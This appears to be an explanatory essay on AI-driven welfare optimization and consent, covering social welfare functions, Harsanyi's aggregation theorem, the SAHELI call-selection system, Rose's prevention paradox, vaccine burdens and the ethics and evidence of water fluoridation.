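# Optimizing Population Welfare Without Individual Consent in AI-Driven Policy

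## What does it mean for an AI to optimize a population's welfare?

Governments have long compared policies by adding up their effects on the people who live under them. Aggregate welfare is the sum, or weighted sum, of how well everyone in a population fares. An optimizer is a system that searches the available policies for the one that scores highest on a stated objective. When the objective is aggregate welfare, the optimizer can select a policy that helps most people a little and leaves a few much worse off, without anyone having asked those few.

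Take a town of 1,000 people with two policies open to it. Policy A gives 990 residents a gain of 1 unit of welfare each and costs the other ten 50 units each. Policy B gives everyone 0.3. Doing nothing gives 0. The totals are:

- A: (990 × 1) − (10 × 50) = 990 − 500 = 490
- B: 1,000 × 0.3 = 300

A system that maximizes the sum therefore selects A by a wide margin. B would have a higher total only if the ten each lost more than 69 units under A, and doing nothing would have a higher total than A only if they each lost more than 99. B's gain per person is so small that residents might hardly notice it. Epidemiologists use the term "prevention paradox" for measures that bring much benefit to a population but little to each person taking part.

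### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function turns a list of individual welfare levels into one number for the whole society. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vᵢ measures how well person i is doing and the shape of F fixes how much each person counts. The simplest useful shape is the weighted sum

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

in which uᵢ is the welfare of person i and wᵢ the weight on it. With every weight at 1, this gives the totals above. Now put a weight of k on the ten who lose under A and leave everyone else at 1. A scores 990 − 500k, B scores 297 + 3k, and B comes out ahead once k passes about 1.38. Anyone who thinks that a unit lost by the ten should count half as much again as a unit gained by the rest ought to reject A. No data about the town could supply that number.

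Weights on particular people are awkward to defend. Another way to favour the badly off is to bend the scale, so that an extra unit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. Computer scientists often use a family of functions with one adjustable parameter, γ, for aversion to inequality, as *When to Ask a Question* (2026) does. Setting γ to 0 gives the plain sum, setting it to 1 gives the product of everyone's utilities (which ranks policies exactly as the sum of their logarithms does), and letting it grow without limit leaves only the worst-off person counting. Suppose everyone in the town starts at a welfare level of 100, so that A leaves ten people at 50. Compared with doing nothing, the scores change as follows:

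| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (γ = 0) | +490 | +300 | A |
| Sum of square roots (γ = ½) | +20.1 | +15.0 | A |
| Sum of natural logarithms (γ = 1) | +2.92 | +3.00 | B |
| Level of the worst-off person (γ → ∞) | −50 | +0.3 | B |

So A ranks above B under a moderate priority for the worse off, but below it under a somewhat stronger one. The ranking also depends on the starting level. If everyone had begun at 60, A would bring the ten down to 10, and B would score higher under the square-root rule too, by 19.3 to 17.8.

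Formal requirements do not settle which row to use. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, sets out three mild axioms that together guarantee that some function of individual costs represents the social ranking, but leave the form of that function open. Its worked example is a power grid that cannot carry all the electricity its customers generate, so the operator has to make some of them cut back. One rule minimizes the total energy lost, another minimizes the largest cut to any one customer, and a third weighs each cut against what that customer could have produced and never shuts anyone off completely. The three rules divide the cuts differently, and each has a respectable policy goal behind it (sustainability, equal access to the grid, keeping investors willing to build).

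### The case for adding up

The best-known argument for using a weighted sum at all is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns prospects, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain. Imagine ranking all prospects by how good they are for each person, and then ranking them again by how good they are overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions:

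1. The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. Each person's ranking obeys them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto condition, "ex ante" because it judges by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

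If all three hold, the overall ranking must match a sum of individual utilities. Here, "utility" means a number derived from comparisons with gambles. If an outcome is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of their best or worst outcome, its utility is halfway between theirs.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an argument for adding up individuals' welfare that needs almost no mathematics. In simplified form, suppose Ann and Bob can each win a prize on a coin toss. In one kind of toss, they both win or both lose. In another, exactly one of them wins. Each has an even chance of the prize either way, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good overall. Let the value of neither winning be zero. By expected utility theory, half the value of both winning then equals half the value of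 Ann winning alone plus half the value of Bob winning alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of both winning is the sum of the values of each winning alone.

Critics dispute the step that treats the two tosses as equally good. The first toss ends in equality however the coin lands, while the second always leaves a winner and a loser, which matters to someone who values equality for its own sake. Greaves records this objection and another, from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that people have the final say on their own tastes but not on matters of fact, and their rankings of risky prospects depend on both their tastes and their factual beliefs.

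Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorem for the sake of argument but object that it adds numbers taken from gambles, whereas utilitarianism adds well-being. If those numbers happened to be the square roots of well-being, the theorem would lead to the second row of the table instead of the first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, given the theorem, the right attitude to inequality between people has to match the right attitude to risk for a single person. For someone with an equal chance of being any resident of the town, policy A offers a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 50, for an average gain of 0.49, and policy B offers 0.3 for certain. A person who is neutral about risk takes A, while a sufficiently cautious person takes B.

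Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, which would make much of the disagreement with Sen and Weymark a dispute about words. That may be right, but the town would still have to decide how much caution to build into its scale. Harsanyi's theorem also allows unequal weights, and equal weights require a further principle of impartiality. Even so, the theorem has become a working assumption in AI research. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it as their reason for considering only weighted sums when an AI's decisions affect many people, and then add optional limits on the harm any one person may suffer.

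### Where the numbers come from

The town example stipulates its units, but an actual system needs something to measure, and the usual candidates are health, income and reported satisfaction. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in a given state of health would be as good as one year in full health; if the answer is two, a year in that state scores one half. For income, economists estimate the sum of money that would change a person's situation as much as the policy does. Satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their lives, often from 0 to 10, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size for two respondents. A policy can also improve one measure and worsen another, as when closing a polluting factory lengthens lives in a town but cuts its wages.

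Adding up people's welfare requires comparing it between people as well as measuring it. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that a sum makes sense only if different people's gains and losses are in common units, while a rule that favours the worst off requires comparing levels of welfare to identify who they are. In 1932, Lionel Robbins influentially rejected the idea that such comparisons mean anything. Harsanyi replies that people make them all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. This seems persuasive for ordinary pleasures and calamities.

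Even a perfect estimate of how badly the ten suffer would leave open how much their suffering should count against everyone else's small gains. Kasy notes, for example, that some models in law and economics just add up the euros, which counts an extra euro for a billionaire the same as one for a starving person. Declining to compare people's welfare does not avoid the problem. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) observes that anyone who backs a policy with uneven effects has already made some comparison. Kasy suggests working backwards from the policies a society adopts to the weights that would justify them. A council that chose A over B on the basis of a weighted sum would have given the ten a weight below 1.38, even if no councillor had thought about it.

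### A working system and three roles

Reports of AI in everyday public health work are still rare. Harrison (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records from 2020 to July 2025 and found only eight reports relevant to high-income countries, excluding those on outbreaks. Most described chatbots, symptom checkers or tools for summarizing evidence.

In a much larger case, the Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to mothers, roughly 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. About 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but the workers can make only a limited number each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the AI system that chose whom to call. A mother scores 1 in any week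 in which she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The system uses past records to predict how a call would change each woman's later listening, then selects the women with the largest expected gains. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, this method cut the loss of listeners by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation cut it by 5.2%, too little to distinguish from chance. SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

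The objective is a sum with equal weights, and it uses listening as a proxy for health. For years nobody had shown that this proxy was sound, because evaluations of the deployed system had consistently measured listening, the same thing the system optimized, according to *Beyond Listenership* (2025). Verma and colleagues have since reported improvements in health behaviour as well, in a study that asked 34,453 women about habits such as taking iron and calcium supplements. The harm here is mild. A woman whose listening would barely change gets no call, however great her need, but she still receives the automated messages. The stakes may be higher elsewhere. In a review of 243 articles, *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, Couture, Roy and colleagues found a recurring fear that the health benefits of such systems will go to privileged groups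 and the burdens to everyone else.

How much the objective matters depends on the AI's role. The AI may only advise, working out the consequences of options from which officials choose. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, makes the general case for using such tools in government. In the town, an advisory AI could report both totals and identify who stands to lose. An AI that designs policy has more influence, because it searches for the measure itself and officials adopt or refuse what it returns. If it returns only the highest-scoring measure, they may never learn that B existed. The AI may also set the policy, with its output taking effect before any official has approved it. An automatic grid controller does this because no committee could rule on power flows in real time. SAHELI's weekly lists come close, though people decided on the goal and the number of calls.

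In each role, someone chose the objective before the search began. Kasy argues that this choice should be under democratic control, above all by the people the decisions affect.

### Consent, benefit and legitimacy

Consent is a person's informed and voluntary permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. A policy with an opt-out applies by default to everyone who does not take a step to leave it. The town could introduce A this way by exempting any resident who files a form. A mandate is a requirement backed by a penalty or the loss of access to something. The town could make A a mandate by fining anyone who refuses to take part. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, and a decision-maker with that right can still decide badly.

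A policy can have consent, benefit or legitimacy without the other two. Suppose the manager of a town's waterworks wants every resident to take a vitamin. In one version, she explains that the evidence is thin, all 1,000 residents agree to try the tablets, and the tablets do nothing. She bought them with public money that only the elected council may spend, and she never consulted it, so her scheme has consent but neither benefit nor legitimacy. In a second version, she secretly adds an effective vitamin to the water supply. Everyone's health improves, but none of the residents agreed to it and she had no right to decide for them. In a third, the council holds hearings, votes lawfully to make the tablets compulsory, and fines people who refuse. The council acts within its rights, but the tablets are useless, and residents who take them only to avoid the fine have not consented.

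Policy A is beneficial, at least in total. But the ten have not agreed to it, and the figure of 490 is irrelevant to who had the right to choose it.

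## How can a policy help a population and almost no one in it?

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the prevention paradox in 1981 and explained the reasoning behind it more fully in 1985. The paradox starts from the fact that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at large risk. Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome, which is much more common among the babies of older mothers.

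| Mother's age | Cases per 1,000 births | Babies born to this group in every 100,000 births | Cases among those babies (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78,000 | 55 |
| 30–34 | 1.3 | 16,000 | 21 |
| 35–39 | 3.7 | 5,000 | 19 |
| 40–44 | 13.1 | 950 | 12 |
| 45 and over | 34.6 | 50 | 2 |

A mother aged 45 or over is about fifty times as likely as a mother under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But mothers under 30 have so many more babies that they account for about half of all cases, while mothers aged 40 or over account for only 13%. A hospital that tested only the older women would miss most cases.

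Heart disease follows the same pattern. In one British prevention project, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and signs of a poor blood supply to the heart. Within five years, 22% of these men had a heart attack, compared with 4% of all the men in the project. Most of the high-risk men still had none, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men. Rose had long been pleased with his low risk, until he realized that heart disease was still the most likely cause of death for a man like him.

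Rose distinguished two strategies of prevention. The high-risk strategy looks for the people most likely to fall ill and treats them, which gives patient and doctor a good reason to act. When Rose and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants and counselled smokers who had other risk factors, the results were excellent because the men knew they had been singled out for a reason. The strategy also makes sense if a treatment's side effects are equally likely for everyone, since people at high risk have the most to gain. But doctors are bad at predicting which individuals will fall ill, and each generation has new high-risk people to find and treat.

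The population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little. Rose calculated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. But most people would have been fine anyway, at least for many years, so they gain very little from taking part. This is what Rose meant by the paradox, though some later work, such as *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, uses the phrase for the underlying arithmetic.

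### Thirty lives among 300 million

Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, gives an example with very small risks. Each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of catching and dying from a disease, so about 60 of them can be expected to die. A preventive measure halves the risk. The number of lives saved is

300,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 30.

The average American accepts a risk of 1 in 10 million on an average car trip, which is so small that hardly anyone would go out of their way to avoid it. Doctors call the number of people who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit the "number needed to treat". *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains that this number is lower when the outcome is common. For a measure that removed the risk from one car trip, it would be ten million.

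When a government could spend the same money on treating people who are already dying, it has to decide whether the thirty lives should count for less because each person's share in them is so small. The medical ethicist Tony Hope imagines the rescue of a trapped miner in which each rescuer's risk falls as the party grows. In a party of 100, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being killed, and in a party of 100,000, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Any rescuer would prefer to join the large party, but it would lose about ten people to save one, while the small party would probably lose nobody. Hope concludes that considering only each person's tiny risk can lead a health service to sacrifice many lives for a few.

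Kelleher is sympathetic but thinks the comparison is imperfect. Joining a rescue adds to a person's risk, whereas a health service that pays for kidney dialysis instead of prevention leaves other people's risks unchanged. His own example avoids this difference. A retreating army leaves behind two automatic guns, one aimed at a single prisoner and the other set to shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. There is time to disable only one gun. Kelleher sees no reason to disable the first gun rather than the second, even though the lone prisoner faces certain death and each of the others has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying.

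If he is right, a death matters just as much when the risk of it was thinly spread, and prevention should come first when it saves more lives than treatment. Kelleher is not sure how far to trust his intuition about the guns, and John (2014) also discusses the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. But Kelleher's example leaves out the burdens of prevention, which matter a good deal in practice. The people whose risk falls in his example do nothing and suffer nothing in return, whereas people have to wear seat belts, and vaccines have side effects.

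### Who bears the cost?

Seat belts, oral polio vaccine and rubella vaccination for boys distribute their burdens in quite different ways, though they can all look like examples of the prevention paradox.

Someone who wears a seat belt accepts slight discomfort on every journey for a small chance that the belt will save their life. Suppose the town of 1,000 people adopts a rule with a similar trade-off. It imposes a burden of 0.2 on each resident and spares ten of them a loss of 50, but nobody can predict which ten. The total gain is (10 × 50) − (1,000 × 0.2) = 300, the same as under policy B. Each resident has a 1% chance of being one of the ten, so each has an expected gain of 0.3 ex ante. Ex post, judged by what actually happens to each person, 990 residents are 0.2 worse off.

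For slow diseases, the number of people who benefit from prevention depends partly on how researchers count them. Wald and Morris (2014), in *Quantifying the health benefits of chronic disease prevention*, object to the usual method, which uses the reduction in relative risk to calculate the share of people who benefit. They would instead count everyone who would have had a heart attack or stroke without the treatment. By their method, more people benefit, but each gains fewer healthy years. So "almost no one" may be an exaggeration for a pill that delays heart attacks, though it is accurate enough for seat belts.

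A vaccine can also do serious harm to a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, and in the United States it caused roughly one case of paralysis for every two or three million doses. That risk was small compared with the risk from polio itself while the disease was spreading. But once the wild virus was gone from the country, the vaccine caused nearly all the polio that people still caught there. In 2000 the United States switched to an injected vaccine made from inactivated virus, which cannot cause the disease.

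The balance of risks can differ between countries as well as over time. In 1998 the drug company Wyeth introduced a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. According to the article *Vaccines*, a type of bowel obstruction appeared in 1 in 12,000 vaccinated American children within nine months. American children with rotavirus might need costly hospital care but seldom died. The infection could be fatal in places without doctors or intravenous fluids, so the vaccine could have been well worth its risk there, even though that risk was hard to justify in the United States.

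Rose worried about harms of this kind. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Risks that small can determine whether a mass programme does more good than harm, yet be hard or impossible to detect. Rose therefore thought there was some reason to presume that removing something harmful, such as tobacco smoke, was safe, but that anyone proposing to add something new, such as a drug or a vaccine, had to produce good evidence of safety. *Combating Disease Mongering* argues that people who took up his population strategy forgot these warnings.

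Policy A works like the polio vaccine if nobody can tell beforehand which ten residents will lose 50. Everyone then has the same favourable odds, but ten people will still end up much worse off.

Vaccinating boys against rubella is different because we know from the start who will gain little. Rubella is usually mild in children, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy may miscarry or have a baby with severe disabilities. Vaccinating boys helps keep the virus away from pregnant women, so the boys bear whatever small risk the injection carries mostly for someone else's sake. Wageningen University's *ZonMW funding for Philosophy project on indirect vaccination* gives two similar examples: vaccinating health workers to protect their patients, and offering boys the human papillomavirus vaccine primarily to protect girls from cervical cancer.

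Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Vaccinating for Whom?*, classifies vaccinations by who makes the decision, who receives the vaccine and who mainly benefits. A nurse who freely chooses a flu vaccine to protect her patients is acting altruistically. Kraaijeveld calls the vaccination "indirect" when her hospital requires it, or when parents vaccinate one child for the sake of another. He separates the two categories because altruism has to be the person's own choice, so a small boy vaccinated against rubella is not acting altruistically, however much others benefit.

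### Thompson's case for sometimes declining

*Rose's Prevention Paradox* (Thompson, 2016) considers whether a government should adopt a preventive measure when the typical person cannot expect to gain from it. Thompson argues that other writers have overlooked the fact that the burdens and benefits fall on the same individuals. Each person gives up one thing for a chance of another, much as they do when they decide whether a long drive is worth the risk. Thompson concludes that a government can be justified in declining some measures that would bring large benefits to the community.

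Kelleher's figures can show how that might happen. For a person with 40 years left to live, or about 21 million minutes, removing a 1-in-10-million chance of death adds about two minutes to their expected life. Now suppose the measure takes up ten minutes of everyone's time, and that this is about as bad as losing ten minutes of life. Nobody has reason to want it. It would save thirty people but use up 3 billion minutes, or about 190 years for every life saved. An optimizer that scored policies only by deaths averted would still choose it over doing nothing.

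Kelleher agrees that a person can reasonably accept a tiny risk for a trivial pleasure, such as driving to the shop for a cupcake. But he concludes that people with so little to gain individually will often not act on their own, so a government that wants to save the thirty may have to persuade or nudge them. That seems right when the measure takes each person only seconds. When the burden on each person outweighs their share of the benefit, it would be odd to nudge them into it for their own good.

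Thompson's argument is strongest for measures like the seat-belt rule, where it need not conflict with adding up welfare. If everyone has the same risk and bears the same burden, a rule whose burden outweighs its expected benefit for each person also does more harm than good in total, provided that the total includes the small burdens.

Unequal risks change this. Suppose that 900 of the town's residents never travel by car, and that the ten people the rule will save are all among the other 100. The 900 still lose 0.2 each, perhaps through taxes for enforcing the rule, and get nothing in return. The 100 each have a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a loss of 50, so each can expect to gain 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. The total gain is still 300, and the typical resident still cannot expect to gain, but now the 900 bear a loss for the benefit of the 100. We cannot decide whether they should have to by appealing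 to trade-offs within one life. Better prediction of individual risks would reveal more cases like this.

Thompson's argument partly applies to oral polio vaccine. Before vaccination, each child is at risk from both the vaccine and the disease, so parents can weigh the two risks on the child's behalf. Afterwards, one child is paralysed and the others are protected, so the harm and the benefit go to different children. With rubella, the main burdens and benefits go to different people from the start, so Thompson's argument does not apply.

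### Dawson's defence of vaccination

The ethicist Angus Dawson defends preventive vaccination against the charge that it distributes benefits and risks unfairly. In *Vaccination and the prevention problem* (2004), he points out that most vaccination programmes aim at herd protection, which exists when so many people are immune that an infection has little chance to spread. Herd protection is a public good because no individual can create it alone and everyone in the population benefits from it. Dawson concludes that it is a mistake to say that vaccination helps only "the population".

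Dawson (2011) explains in *Public Health Ethics* that vaccinated people are less likely to be exposed to an infection and less likely to fall ill if they are. Herd protection also shields newborn babies, people too ill to be vaccinated and people for whom the vaccine did not work.

The benefits can be very large. According to *Childhood Vaccination* (1984), by the Office of Health Economics, a British research group, England and Wales had about 61,000 cases of diphtheria and about 3,000 deaths a year in the 1930s. A national vaccination campaign began in 1942, and within ten years the annual figures had fallen to 376 cases and 23 deaths. Dawson accepts that better food, water and sanitation also helped to reduce deaths from infectious disease, but thinks that sceptics who credit them with most of the improvement underestimate vaccines. Nobody could name the children whom vaccination saved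 from dying of diphtheria in 1952, but it would be strange to conclude that it had done almost nothing for anyone.

This is a good argument for having a vaccination programme rather than none, but a weaker answer to a parent who asks what one more injection will do. Once enough other children are immune, an unvaccinated child benefits from herd protection too, and Dawson concedes that the child's own interests may then seem to favour avoiding even a slight risk from the vaccine. He answers that the child may one day travel somewhere without such protection.

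*The moral obligation to be vaccinated* offers another answer, similar to Rose's arithmetic. Each refusal raises the risk to other people only very slightly, but the possible harm is grave and many people are exposed, so even a slight increase matters. Both answers have some force, but the second appeals to the parent's concern for other people's children and no longer relies on the claim that each participant gains enough to justify taking part.

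Herd protection helps to justify vaccination against polio, but not against tetanus, which does not spread from person to person. It also has no bearing on seat belts, since a belt mainly protects its wearer. A child who receives the oral polio vaccine shares in the herd protection it creates, but that does little to make up for being paralysed by the vaccine. Dawson acknowledges this, and thinks that where health authorities strongly encourage vaccination for the sake of herd protection, they must take compensation for injuries very seriously and should avoid even the appearance of sacrificing individuals unnecessarily. The United States ended vaccine-caused paralysis by switching to the inactivated polio vaccine.

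Boys vaccinated against rubella share in herd protection, but they had little to fear from the disease, so the benefit to them is slight. A better argument for vaccinating them is Dawson's separate claim that people have a moral obligation not to pass on serious infections when a vaccine could prevent it. That obligation is to others, so the argument would hold even if the boys gained nothing.

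## Who gains and who pays when water is fluoridated?

Fluoridation adds fluoride to public water to prevent tooth decay. Parents who doubt that another vaccine will help their child can usually refuse it, even if refusing has consequences, but a household cannot refuse fluoride in its tap water because every building on the network gets the same supply. Fluoridation therefore raises the question of how far a small benefit to many people can justify a measure that allows no individual exemptions.

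Bacteria in the mouth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves the mineral in tooth enamel. Fluoride helps replace the lost mineral while the damage is still microscopic. *How effective and cost-effective is water fluoridation for adults?* recounts that early US researchers found about 50% less decay where the water contained 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams of fluoride per litre. American water systems began adding fluoride in 1945, and US health authorities now recommend 0.7 milligrams per litre. In *The ethics of community water fluoridation*, Patel, Patrick and Dyer (2025) estimate that about 400 million people in 25 countries drink fluoridated water. Another 50 million drink water that naturally contains about as much fluoride.

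### How much decay does it prevent?

*Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 157 studies for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. In 21 studies, researchers compared places that had started fluoridating with places that had little fluoride in their water, examining people's teeth within three years of the change and again at the end of the study. One study followed a place that had stopped fluoridating, and the other 135 concerned marks on teeth. None was randomized. The reviewers had limited confidence in all the results because towns that fluoridate may differ from other towns in diet or dental care, and an examiner who knows where a child lives may see what they expect.

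The benefit seems to have shrunk since fluoride toothpaste came into wide use around 1975. The 2015 version of the review, summarized in *Comments on recent community water fluoridation studies*, estimated that fluoridation reduced decayed, missing and filled teeth by 35% for baby teeth, or about 1.8 teeth per child, and by 26% for permanent teeth. But many of the studies it covered were done before the toothpaste was widely used. In the two later studies that measured baby teeth, the difference was about a quarter of a tooth per child.

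For a town with 1,000 children, the 2024 review's estimates come to roughly the following:

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed, missing or filled baby teeth avoided | 240 | −30 to 520 |
| Extra children with no decay in their baby teeth | 40 | −10 to 90 |
| Extra children with no decay in their permanent teeth | 30 | −10 to 70 |
| Children with marks that affect how their teeth look | 120 | 80 to 170 |
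| Children with marks of any kind | 400 | 350 to 440 |

The first three rows are based on studies done after 1975, and all three intervals include no benefit. The last two rows come from the 2015 version of the review and are for water with 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre.

Supporters of fluoridation draw more confident conclusions from the evidence. In *Water fluoridation today*, Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues (2026) consider its effectiveness well established and argue that fluoridated water and fluoride toothpaste each add to the other's effect. This claim is compatible with a small extra effect from fluoridated water where most children already brush with fluoride toothpaste. Cochrane notes that the larger, older estimates may still be relevant in countries with a lot of decay and little access to fluoride toothpaste.

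Percentages can make the benefit look larger than it is. *Cheney weighs ending water fluoridation as city faces infrastructure costs, PFAS priorities* (KXLY, 2026), a local news report from Washington State, gives the common figure of about 25% less decay. If the average child would otherwise have one decayed tooth, that is a quarter of a tooth, so the figure need not conflict with the Cochrane review. In *The Science and Ethics of Water Fluoridation* (2001), Cohen and Locker complained that advocates exaggerated the benefits by quoting percentages, and that communities could not make an informed choice without a full account of the benefits and risks.

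### Marks on teeth

Children who swallow too much fluoride while their permanent teeth are forming may develop dental fluorosis, which usually appears as faint white lines or streaks. More noticeable marks are rare, though some people dislike how they look. Cohen and Locker objected to dismissing fluorosis as "cosmetic", citing a study in which 10- to 17-year-olds noticed even very mild marks and were less satisfied with the look of their teeth.

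An optimizer would have to decide how many decayed teeth one case of fluorosis is worth. If fluoridation caused all 120 of the cases that affect appearance, each would have to count as much as two decayed baby teeth to cancel out the 240 teeth saved. But some of those children would have had fluorosis anyway, since they also swallow toothpaste and many water supplies contain some natural fluoride. On the other hand, baby teeth fall out, while fluorosis affects permanent teeth. Someone who cares mainly about pain and anaesthetics will probably favour fluoridation, but someone who thinks a town should not mark children's teeth without asking may not.

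### The dispute over children's IQ

In an August 2024 monograph, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that children with higher fluoride exposures, such as those whose drinking water contains more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, tend to have lower IQs. It did not have enough data to tell whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre affects children's IQ.

In January 2025, Kyla Taylor and colleagues published *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, a meta-analysis of 74 studies. Most of the studies were from China and none were from the United States, and the team judged 52 of them to be at high risk of bias. In studies that compared groups with higher and lower exposure, the more exposed children scored about 0.45 standard deviations lower, or roughly seven IQ points. The team found no clear association between fluoride and IQ when they looked only at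 water with less than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre. In the pooled studies that measured fluoride in urine, which reflects what people absorb from food and toothpaste as well as water, each additional milligram per litre was associated with an IQ score 1.63 points lower.

The dentist Steven Levy replied in the same journal that many weak studies from places unlike the United States were a poor guide to American policy. Levy also doubted that single urine samples measure long-term exposure well. In another commentary, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues took the results as a reason to reconsider whether people should swallow fluoride at all. Later in 2025, John Robert Warren and colleagues reported on a large national sample of Americans who had been in high school in 1980. Those who grew up with recommended levels of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who grew up with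 little. The researchers inferred exposure from where people lived, and the tests did not measure IQ, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large harm at ordinary levels.

A small harm would be much harder to rule out, and it could still matter. If fluoridation lowered every child's IQ by one point, which nobody has shown, no parent would notice. But if IQ scores follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the number of children scoring below 70 would rise from about 2,280 to about 2,660 in every 100,000. This is Rose's arithmetic in reverse, with a slight harm to everyone producing hundreds of serious cases. Nobody could say which of these children would otherwise have scored above 70.

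So far, the evidence of harm is fairly good for water with more than twice the recommended level of fluoride, but weak for water at the recommended level.

### Who gains most, and who pays?

Children in poor families have the most to gain in principle. Fluoridated water reaches children whose parents cannot afford a dentist or do not supervise brushing. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Ethical Considerations in Community Water Fluoridation* (2018), an ethics advisory group's report to Canada's chief dental officer, noted that 32% of Canadians, and 50% of those with lower incomes, had no dental insurance. Tooth decay was the leading reason for elective surgery under general anaesthetic in children's hospitals, and Indigenous children were the largest group needing it.

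There is little evidence that fluoridation narrows the gap in tooth decay between rich and poor. Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues found only one study done after 1975 that reported on social differences, and deprivation did not seem to change the effect of fluoridation. If fluoride prevents the same share of decay in every child, the children who would otherwise have the most decay still benefit most. This is a plausible inference, but the review has too little data to confirm it.

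The review also found no eligible studies of decay in adults. Moore and colleagues have since published results from the LOTUS study, which used the dental records of 6.4 million people aged 12 and over in England between 2010 and 2020. Patients in fluoridated areas had 3% fewer invasive treatments, such as fillings and extractions, and 2% fewer decayed, missing or filled teeth. Fluoridation cost about £10 per person over the decade, while the National Health Service spent about £22 less per person on treatment. Moore and colleagues found no compelling evidence that fluoridation reduced inequality.

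Taxpayers or water customers pay for the equipment and the chemical. The risk of fluorosis falls on young children, because it can develop only while the enamel is forming. A child who brushes well already has some protection from decay and so gains less from the water, but may run much the same risk of fluorosis as a child who never brushes. A person with no teeth left gains nothing. Cohen and Locker warn that those most likely to benefit are not necessarily those most at risk. Thompson's comparison with trade-offs inside a single life still applies to a child who might otherwise have needed fillings, but it does little to justify fluoridation to the child who brushes well.

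### The "mass medication" argument

Many opponents would object even if fluoridation were perfectly safe. Cross and Carton (2003), in *Fluoridation*, argue that water authorities are giving an unlicensed medicine to large populations without informed consent or a doctor's supervision. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Fluoride in drinking water is a medicine.
2. Adding it to the supply treats everyone who drinks the water.
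3. People on the network cannot reasonably avoid it.
4. Nobody may treat people with a medicine unless they have given informed consent.
5. Some residents have not consented.

If all five are true, fluoridation is wrong however many teeth it saves.

Cross and Carton support the first premise with legal definitions of a medicine as something used to treat or prevent disease, which fluoride is. Waterworks add chlorine to make water safe to drink, but they add fluoride to protect people's teeth. Yet nobody would say that a town whose wells naturally contain 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre is medicating its residents, so perhaps the purpose makes the difference. But the same definition would also make medicines of the iodine in table salt and the vitamin D in milk, both of which Canada requires. Shakeri and Kugathasan, in *Revisiting the Ethical Framework Governing Water Fluoridation and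 Food Fortification*, accept that the argument also applies to these foods. Anyone who considers iodized salt harmless therefore needs a further reason to object to fluoride, beyond its being a medicine.

New Zealand's courts have considered the second premise. In 2012 the South Taranaki District Council decided to fluoridate the water of two small towns, Patea and Waverley. The campaign group New Health New Zealand sued, relying on section 11 of the country's Bill of Rights Act, which gives everyone the right to refuse medical treatment. The lower courts held that the right did not cover such a public health measure. In 2018 four of the five Supreme Court judges disagreed and concluded that people with no practical alternative to fluoridated water are undergoing medical treatment.

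The campaigners still lost. Four of the five judges upheld the council's power to fluoridate, though not all for the same reasons, and the Chief Justice, Sian Elias, dissented. Rights under the Act are subject to reasonable limits that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. So although the court largely accepted the first three premises, the council won because a right to refuse treatment can have justified exceptions.

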